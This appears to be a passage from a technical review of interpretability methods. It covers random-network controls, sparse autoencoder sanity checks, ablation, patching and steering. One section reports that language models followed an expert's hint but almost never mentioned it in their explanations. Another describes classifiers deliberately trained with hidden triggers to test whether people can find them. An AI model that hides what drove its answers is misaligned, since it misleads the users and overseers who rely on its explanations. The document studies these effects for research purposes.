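An untrained network lacks all learning, so it provides a different test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most current language models.) They used several versions of each model:

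- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with random numbers of similar size in place of its weights, either throughout or everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token;
- the trained model with noise as its input, so that a token got a new random list of numbers each time it occurred.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 random features from each autoencoder, based on the texts that activated the feature. It then used each explanation to judge marked snippets, much as in the tests Chen examined.

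Trained and randomized models often got similar scores. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the version given noise as input stayed near chance. The trained and randomized versions differed more in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found clear differences. In Anthropic's 2023 work, automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In a study of chess models, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure after training.

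Features from randomized and trained models differed more than their average interpretability scores suggested. One feature from a randomized model was active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Most features in randomized models responded to one token or a few. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had explanations that predicted their activations well.

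### A feature can be true of the data

Heap and colleagues suggest that an untrained network may preserve structure that is already in its input. Suppose each token's list of numbers, *x*, is a combination of a few active themes:

*x* = *Dz*

Here *z* lists the strength of each theme, most of which are zero, and the matrix *D* gives each theme a direction. A random layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, which gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but leaves the same few themes active, so an autoencoder can still find them.

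The "Stark" feature is a simple case because every "Stark" enters the model as the same list of numbers. Random weights scramble the list in much the same way each time, so the autoencoder can learn to recognize the result. Using noise as the input removes this regularity, which would explain why those scores were near chance. In small simulations, random networks also seemed to make their input sparser, so they may add some structure themselves. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

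A person who rated the "Stark" feature as coherent would therefore be right, because it responds to a recognizable pattern that predicts which new texts activate it. This coherence doesn't show that the model learned the pattern, since the text and the fixed code for each token are enough to produce it.

Finding a similar feature in an untrained control network shows that training wasn't needed to create the feature, but not whether the trained model uses it. A trained model may rely heavily on a feature that only carries a word forward to later layers.

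### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder uses their directions to rebuild the layer's activations. The study compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

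- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay random.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine what activates each feature stay random.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and may move during training, but their cosine similarity to the starting point must stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction).

To score interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 random features based on up to 15 texts that strongly activated it. A second copy used the description to sort 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 random texts that did not.

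In the headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, while the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a labelled concept such as sentiment. Editing measures how well changing the features alters one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. These results suggest that random autoencoders do almost as well as trained ones, but the baseline scores come from different baselines. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

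| Autoencoder | Variation in activations explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across the models and layers in the study, trained autoencoders explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The interpretability scores come from a single training run.

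The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest on interpretability (0.88 against 0.90), is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction, whereas two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder also trains freely in this baseline. The interpretability score depends on which texts activate a feature, and the encoder determines that. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

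Still, that 30% is a warning, because some features with essentially random activation patterns had descriptions that predicted their activations fairly well, and a layer with 73,728 features offers many chances for this to happen. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two versions, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

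### What these scores imply about human raters

Language models produced the interpretability scores in both studies. The results show directly that an automated score can be high when much of the learning it is supposed to detect is missing. Their implications for human ratings depend on how closely people and language models agree.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gave people and a language model the same intruder task on 56 sparse autoencoder features. People found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the model's. People mostly found the features easier to interpret than the model did. The correlation was somewhat lower in *C²R*, at 0.74 between people and GPT-5-mini, although their individual answers nearly always matched.

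People would therefore probably also find many features from untrained networks coherent. They might rate them higher than a language model would, because a feature that always responds to the same word has a very obvious theme. This is an inference, because the comparisons between people and language models used features from trained models, and neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues asked lay people to rate features from their controls. Raters might distinguish features of trained and untrained networks if asked how abstract each theme was. Mixing features from an untrained network into an ordinary rating study would settle whether people find them coherent, with fairly little extra work.

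Until someone does this, comparing scores with guessing is a poor substitute for a control. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons in a language model designed to keep few neurons active scored 0.866 on a test of this kind, compared with 0.565 for a standard model and 0.5 for guessing. The gap between the two models is good evidence that the design makes neurons easier to describe. Scoring above 0.5 shows less, because Heap and colleagues' randomized models also did much better than chance.

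### Controls that reveal a difference

Stricter measurements can separate trained networks from untrained ones. *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) examined a pair of networks that had learned from the pictures and sound of videos. Inputs came from 34 classes of action, and a unit counted as having a strong preference if at least four of the five inputs that activated it most were from the same class. Units in the trained networks had strong preferences for 10 classes in pictures and 11 in sound, compared with one class each in networks with random weights.

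Whether a study finds face-selective units in untrained networks can depend on its significance threshold. Across 100 untrained image networks, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* found that an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in one layer responded more to faces than to other images at a significance level of 0.001. Chance would produce about 43 at most. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* used a much stricter level, about 7 in a trillion, and found units selective for categories such as faces in trained networks but not in untrained ones. The studies also used different images and networks, so the threshold may not be the only reason their results differ. But units can evidently have a weak preference for faces without training, and calling one a "face unit" doesn't show how strong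 its preference is.

Comparing features with concepts that people have already labelled may also help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several such measures on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Scores on its new measures fell sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, in one case almost to zero. But the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on CKNNA, an existing measure. Researchers can run the same check on a measure before using it to judge features.

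### Measuring one thing and claiming another

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, and that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated margin of error and a comparison with meaningful alternatives. It separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

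- **Estimation error:** a different sample would have given a different answer.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as any short label does for a neuron that responds to both trains and invertebrates.
- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, as "doctor" and "male" did in Lee and colleagues' imaginary translation system.
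- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the study measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another.

Coherence ratings don't show how a network uses a unit, which is the main problem with using them to explain the network. Asking 5,000 people to rate the same nine photographs of dog heads would make the estimation error tiny, but it would not show whether the network uses the unit to recognize dogs.

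The paper's experiments show how a control can expose such a mismatch. The researchers trained probes, simple models that read a property from a network's activations, on every layer of BERT. The probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. The researchers then randomized BERT's weights 100 times and trained probes on each version. On film reviews, none of the trained layers did significantly better than the random versions, although the later layers came closer. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. The activations contained the relevant information in both tasks, but much of it came from the words themselves, so a successful probe was weak evidence that BERT had computed anything.

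The comparison needs only a simple formula:

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random versions)

If none of 100 random versions scores as high as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty versions are enough to get below 0.05. A small p rules out only the alternative that the researcher built. It does not help choose between the interpretations "doctor" and "male", which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem. The paper also exempts studies of what people understand. Ratings are the right measure for a designer who only wants to know whether people find a set of pictures clear.

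### Whether visualizations activate the same units as photographs

Researchers can also keep the trained network and change the input. Feature visualizations are supposed to help explain how a network processes ordinary photographs. If they do, a visualization for "cat" should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using an unmodified InceptionV1. They used visualizations for units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class.

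At every layer, they measured the similarity of activations in three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a visualization for its class. They scaled the results so that pairs of photographs from the same class scored 1 and pairs from different classes scored 0.

Visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. A photograph of a cat and a visualization for "cat" activated these layers about as differently as a photograph of a cat and one of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, because a synthetic image can show a cat with unusual colours and edges. But the mismatch continued into layers that researchers usually say respond to complex patterns and parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain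 how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports. The similarity score covers all the units in a layer, so it could be low even if the few units that matter most for "cat" were active in both cases. The test also used only visualizations for the last layer, whereas raters usually judge pictures for units further inside the network. The test does show that a recognizable picture can produce very different activity from the photographs it is supposed to represent. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that passing the test would not prove a visualization reliable.

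They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations misleading while its accuracy barely changes.

### When a visualization is guaranteed to be reliable

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what a person could work out about a unit from perfect visualizations. They assumed the person knows which image activates the unit most, which activates it least, and how strong both activations are. The person has to predict the unit's activation for a new image.

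One strategy for predicting a unit's activation on a new image is to always guess halfway between its minimum and maximum. If activations run from 0 to 10, a guess of 5 is never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other strategy is guaranteed to do better if the person knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any method of reading the visualizations, there is a possible unit with the same visualizations for which the method's largest error is at least 5. No method can guarantee a right answer even to the easier question of whether the new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

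A unit that depends on just two pixels shows why. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 1, and the unit follows one of two rules:

- Rule A: activation = 0.9 × first pixel + 0.1 × second pixel
- Rule B: activation = 0.1 × first pixel + 0.9 × second pixel

Under both rules, the activation reaches its maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and its minimum of 0 when both are black, so the visualizations are identical. But if the first pixel is white and the second is black, the activation is 0.9 under rule A and 0.1 under rule B.

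Visualizations guarantee accurate predictions only for very simple functions, such as one that never changes or a straight line with a single input. If a person knows that the activation can change only slowly from one image to the next, the visualizations can also show which extreme a new image is closer to. Real units in image networks are far more complicated than these simple functions, and researchers rarely know enough about a unit to assume that its activation changes slowly.

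The theorem concerns guarantees, so visualizations may still be useful in practice. In the matching tests, people who saw visualizations did much better than chance, at least when the photographs came from the two ends of the ranking. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always looking at real images too.

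## Tests that change the network or plant a known answer

A description can predict when a unit activates without showing what the rest of the network does with the activation. Researchers can investigate this by changing the activation and observing the output. Such an experiment can support claim 4, that the unit affects the output, and a well-designed one can support claim 5, that it does so in the way the description implies. Researchers can also test their methods on networks in which they have planted the right answer.

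### Three ways to intervene

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. The researcher runs the network normally, then runs it again on the same inputs while holding the unit's activation at zero, its average, or a value taken from another input. The choice of value can matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that holding units at their average did more damage than holding them at zero.

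Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a carefully chosen input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give this example:

1. Run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one part of the model.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the saved activation.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

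Steering, which Ronge and colleagues used on the coffee feature, often pushes an activation far beyond its usual range.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a unit is necessary on the inputs tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context. Both can support claim 4, but steering gives weaker support because it may put the network into a state that no real input produces. *Many Are My Names* (2026) acknowledges this problem. It set steering strength by a convention that kept the output readable, so it draws conclusions only about the direction and consistency of effects.

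Claim 5 requires a prediction about which outputs will change and which will stay the same. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take their benchmark from a 2025 experiment with the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed a feature they had labelled "Texas" and activated one for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the model had merely started to make mistakes, the result would have supported only claim 4. "Sacramento" supports claim 5, because few other descriptions of the two features would have predicted it. (The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the answer came from the model itself.)

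Many interventions are less conclusive. Šekrst and Geld describe an intervention in which researchers changed a model's internal state from one they interpreted as "even numbers are rewarded" to one they interpreted as "even numbers are penalized". The model's choices changed as expected, but they would have done so whether the state was a belief, a copy of the task instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

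The effect must also be larger than a control effect, since almost any large change to a layer will alter some outputs. If removing a "dog" unit lowers accuracy on dogs by 3 points, and removing a typical unit of similar strength from the same layer lowers it as much, the experiment doesn't support the label.

### Do readable units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

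selectivity = (average activation for the top class − average for all other classes) ÷ (sum of the two averages)

A unit with an average activation of 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers measured each unit's importance by ablating it alone and recording how much worse the network performed. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with importance (0.095). In a network for small photographs, the correlation was negative (−0.428), so the more selective units tended to matter less. Selective units were no more important than others in an ImageNet classifier either.

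This is a good reason not to assume that a unit is important just because it looks like a "dog unit". But class selectivity differs from coherence. A unit that responds to wheels has an obvious theme, yet its class selectivity may be low because cars, bicycles and lorries all activate it. Morcos and colleagues say they did not study selectivity for such features.

Their measure of importance could also miss effects limited to a few classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit seldom lowers overall accuracy much but can significantly reduce accuracy on a few classes. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy by 30 points on just three classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.09 points.

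Another problem, raised in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), is that ablating units in a finished network cannot show whether the network needed selective units to learn. Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training and found that the networks did not need selectivity, which sometimes made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters during the first few passes through the training data.

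In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A program that marks objects, parts, materials and colours in photographs supplied the labels for the 512 units in one layer, so no raters were involved. The researchers ranked the units by how much accuracy on one class fell when they removed each unit, and tested the ranking on new photographs.

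| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units, which had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the ski-resort score to 64.0%. For the other classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class also lowered its score, to 53.0% on average.

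A large drop was to be expected, since the researchers picked the units whose removal did the most damage. The labels are better evidence, because they came from a separate analysis and make sense for a ski resort. Overall accuracy barely changed, which also shows that the damage was specific. However, this experiment started from a class and found its units. A stricter test of the label "snow" would remove the snow units and check whether accuracy falls on all snowy scenes but not on others.

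Bau and colleagues came closer to that test using a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 units labelled "tree" erased more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 "door" units added doors in sensible places, such as where a window had been, but added none in the sky. The labels predicted both what would change and what would not, as claim 5 requires.

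In the scene classifier, the units that mattered to many classes also matched their labels best. This is compatible with Morcos and colleagues' result because a unit may be easy to name and important without being selective for any one class. A snow unit, for example, can help the classifier recognize ski resorts, glaciers and igloos.

### Testing descriptions of language model neurons

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these descriptions by observation and by intervention.

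The observational test used 300 neurons sampled from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. Each neuron was tested on sentences containing words that fit its description and sentences containing words that activated it. On average, 64% of the fitting words activated the neuron, and 50% of the activating words fit the description. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. Descriptions assigned to random neurons did far worse, so the original descriptions contained real information, but they were wrong too often to rely on.

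The original scores did not reveal these errors because they came from only ten excerpts per neuron, the five most activating and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts will include it only about 0.5% of the time. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score.

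The intervention test used patching. If a neuron represents years, then inserting its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024. Huang and colleagues designed similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places. In each layer, they patched growing shares of the neurons, starting with those that ranked highest by one of three methods:

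- **The GPT-4 score** for a description that named the concept. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones. Numbers were the only exception.
- **Random order.** This was the control.
- **Measured activations**, which put first the neurons that responded most reliably to the concept. This method did much better than the other two. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons produced 80% of the effect.

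The researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. A failure on one task is weak evidence against a neuron's description, because the neuron might matter in another task, but repeated failures make the description less credible. Ranking neurons by their measured activations worked, which suggests that knowing accurately what activates neurons can help find the ones that matter, at least in groups of hundreds. The written labels were too inaccurate to help in this way.

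Some labels are also too vague to refute. Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts a response to a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to".

### Describing what a unit does to the output

A unit may respond to one kind of text and promote another. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found a feature that responds mainly to text about competition in business and finance but makes the model more likely to write about war. It seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A rater who saw only the passages that activate the feature could reasonably label it "business competition" and would miss its effect on the model's output.

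Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual way of describing a feature, which uses the inputs that activate it most, with two methods based on the model's output. The first calculates which words the feature would promote if its direction were fed straight into the model's last step. The second amplifies the feature while the model reads random text, and lists the words whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of words into a description.

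To test a description, the researchers steered the feature and two random features while the model continued phrases such as "I think". A language model then judged which of the three sets of text matched the description. The random features are a useful control because the judge cannot succeed just by noticing that a text is odd.

For one group of sparse autoencoder features in the language model Gemma-2 2B, descriptions based on inputs passed this test 49.2% of the time, while descriptions from the two output-based methods passed 56.5% and 54.9% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, so even at 56.5%, the judge knew the answer in only about a third of cases. In other comparisons, the gap between input-based and output-based descriptions was often larger, up to 15 to 30 points.

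Descriptions based on inputs better predicted what activates a feature, and combining both kinds usually gave the best results on both tests. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) therefore uses activating inputs to describe features in early layers and promoted words to describe those in later ones. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses steering to describe image features. Its descriptions scored much better than those from steering with random directions of the same size.

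### Backup parts and dormant pathways

An important unit may seem unimportant if another part of the network takes over when the unit is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts, such as which sport a person plays. The paper compares a layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when a researcher ablates the layer and lets the rest of the network respond.

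McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since ablation should also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than usual. If a layer normally adds 3 to the answer's score, and a later layer makes up 2 of that after ablation, the score falls by only 1.

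*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same effect on a million tokens in another model, Pythia-1B. For many attention heads in later layers, other parts of the model partly compensated when a head was ablated. Ablating a sparse autoencoder feature can similarly understate its importance if other features carry the same information, as *Many Are My Names* points out. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence against claim 4.

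Patching can also produce the opposite mistake. Makelov and colleagues show how with a tiny network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden neurons:

- The first neuron holds *x*, but nothing later in the network uses it.
- The second neuron is always 0. It would affect the output if it changed, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.
- The third neuron holds *x* and passes it on.

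The output is 0 × the first neuron + 2 × the second + 1 × the third. For an input of 1, the neurons hold (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. If a researcher then patches a direction that combines the first two neurons equally, using an input of 5, their sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The neurons now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch changes the output exactly as it would if this direction carried the input, but in normal use the input reaches the output only through the third neuron. The patch takes a difference in the activation of a neuron that has no effect on the output and uses it to activate another neuron that is normally inactive.

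Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. They gave the model sentences about two people, such as Mary and John on a shopping trip, that stop after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", which the model predicts partly by tracking the order of the names. They searched for directions that carry this order and patched them to make the model prefer "John". The table shows how far the preference for the correct name fell. A drop of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

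| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference | After removing the part that cannot affect the output |
|---|---|---|
| A direction in one layer's neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| All of that layer's neurons | −8% | – |
| A direction in the running total that passes between layers | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The direction in the layer's neurons looked important, but it lost most of its effect when the researchers removed its inactive part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the running total kept nearly all of its effect.

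In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They applied the same check to the third neuron in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct one. That neuron failed too, because patching from 5 into 1 after the removal step gave 1.8 instead of 5. The check can therefore reject a correct interpretation. They also point out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift matters when several parts of the model contribute to the result.

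The reply shows that this check is unreliable, but the ambiguity remains. A successful patch shows that a network can respond to a change along some direction, while claim 5 is about what the network does on ordinary inputs. The researcher needs other evidence for claim 5, such as the effect of patching the whole layer. Wu and colleagues themselves call the original paper's contribution extremely valuable.

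### Stating assumptions and possible refutations

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers should list the assumptions that connect an intervention to a causal claim. A patching study would list the assumptions that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway, that the study covered all the parts that matter, and that its measure reflects the behaviour of interest. They also ask researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

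None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section for such assumptions, and eight at least partly treated a good test score as a substitute. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the full texts. Lin and Liu do not claim to have measured how common the problem is.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a control for each kind of evidence. The control should resemble the real test as closely as possible but contain no information about the variable in question.

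| Evidence | Another explanation | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts account for most of an effect | These parts matter for everything | Equally important parts from the same layer have the same effect |
| Patching changes the output | Any foreign activation would change it | A patch from an unrelated input has the same effect |
| A direction predicts a variable, and changing it alters the output | Fitting any direction to this data would give similar results | A direction fitted to shuffled labels has the same effect |

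An experiment in the same paper shows why the choice of control matters. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a wrong option. This hint raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, but the models hardly ever mentioned the hint when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction that carried the hint and affected the computation behind the explanation.

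In one model, a direction predicted the hint very accurately, and changing it had a clearly larger effect than changing a random direction, which is where many studies would have stopped. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the hint named. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the causal claim is "not established", because the model might use the hint in a way the experiment missed.

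### Networks with planted answers

In most networks, nobody knows the right interpretation, so nobody can be sure that a method has found it. One solution is to test the method on a network with a mechanism that researchers built themselves. Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know which algorithm the network runs. A simpler option is to test the method on the output neurons of an image classifier, because each one stands for a known class.

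*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) checks a method for testing labels by applying it to output neurons, whose correct labels are known. An image generator makes pictures from a label, and the score is the chance that one of them activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does. In one classifier, correct labels scored 0.98 on average and random labels 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The test distinguishes right labels from wrong ones when the difference is large. It measures what activates a neuron, so it bears on claim 2 rather than claims 4 and 5.

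Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked whether people could find a planted mechanism with the help of synthetic images. They trained an ImageNet classifier to make 12 specific mistakes, each in response to a trigger:

- **Patches:** a small picture pasted into a photograph. A smiley face, for example, made the classifier answer "bullfrog".
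- **Styles:** a texture spread over the whole image, such as jellybeans or wood grain.
- **Natural objects:** things already in the photograph. A fork made the classifier answer "cicada".

The patches and styles caused the intended mistake 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural objects 31% to 43% of the time.

The study compared nine ways of making images that might reveal a trigger. Ten groups of 100 people saw images from one method or from all nine, and picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, which means that, after correcting for guessing, they knew the answer in at most 43% of cases. Seeing images from all nine methods gave the best result, but not by a significant margin. No method was generally successful at revealing the style triggers.

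Casper and colleagues also compared pictures of the output neuron for the mistaken class with pictures of ten inner neurons that strongly promoted it. The pictures of inner neurons were less helpful. The researchers think that groups of neurons recognize a trigger together, and that many of the pictures showed things unrelated to it. People could therefore rate each of the ten pictures as coherent and still miss the mechanism that causes the mistake.

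Planted mechanisms may differ from those that networks learn by themselves. Networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. The natural objects are probably the most realistic of the three types of trigger, because they appear in ordinary photographs and work less reliably. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much a failure on their test counts against a method. But if planted triggers are easier to find than real faults, there is little reason to trust a method that misses them to find real faults.

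To make the known answer more realistic, *Sparse Transformer* uses a language model that learns from children's stories instead of following a program. Only eight neurons per layer can be active at a time, so researchers know which neurons produced a layer's output and can check whether other methods recover them. Features from a standard sparse autoencoder matched the true neurons' output directions with an average similarity of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Researchers still have to rely on descriptions for what each neuron means, and larger models without this restriction may organize their computations differently.

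The same study traced one prediction, that Jack, who is hungry, is looking for something to "eat". Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the word's original probability. When the researchers set a "hunger" neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. The words that became less likely were those one would expect from the neuron's label, which is some evidence for claim 5, although the value was far outside the neuron's normal range.

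### One unit from rating to intervention

Suppose a unit in an image classifier has the label "dog". Twenty raters who don't know the label give the nine photographs that activate the unit most an average coherence score of 4.6 out of 5, and give random sets 1.8. In a matching test with photographs from the whole activation range, people are right 85% of the time. Across a large random sample of photographs, the label correlates at 0.6 with the unit's activation. These results support claims 1 to 3, but nobody has yet looked at the classifier's answers.

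Before ablating the unit, the researcher predicts in writing that accuracy on dogs will fall by at least 5 percentage points and that accuracy on other photographs will fall no further than it does for control units. The controls are 50 units from the same layer that activate about as often and as strongly as the unit being tested. The researcher ablates each unit separately and tests the classifier on 1,000 photographs of dogs and 1,000 other photographs.

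| Photographs | Fall for a typical control unit | A result that supports "dog" | A result that refutes "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.2 points | 8.0 points | 8.1 points |
| Cats, foxes and bears | 1.0 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Fur coats and teddy bears | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Cars and buildings | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In the supporting result, the unit's effect on dogs exceeds the typical control effect by 6.8 points. If none of the 50 control units has an effect as large, p is 1/51, or about 0.02. In the refuting result, the loss on dogs is just as large, but there are also losses on cats and coats, so "fur" is a better description. A researcher who tested only dogs would have confirmed the wrong label. Claim 4 still holds, but claim 5 fails for "dog".

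Third, accuracy on dogs might fall by only 1.3 points, about the same as for the controls. Other units may be compensating, so the researcher could ablate the ten units with the most similar activations at once. If accuracy on dogs falls by 20 points, compared with 4 for matched groups of ten, the units probably contribute jointly to recognizing dogs. If it falls by 4 points whether these ten or the matched groups are ablated, there is still no evidence that the classifier uses the original unit to recognize dogs, however clearly the nine photographs show them.

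Patching can also test the label. The researcher records the unit's activation on photographs of dogs, inserts it while the network processes photographs of sheep, and predicts that the average probability of a dog breed will rise from 2% to at least 8%. Changing control units by the same amount raises it to 3%. If patching the unit raises it to 9% and leaves the probabilities for cats and cows almost unchanged, the label passes. If those probabilities rise just as much, the unit raises the probabilities of animals in general, and "dog" is too narrow.
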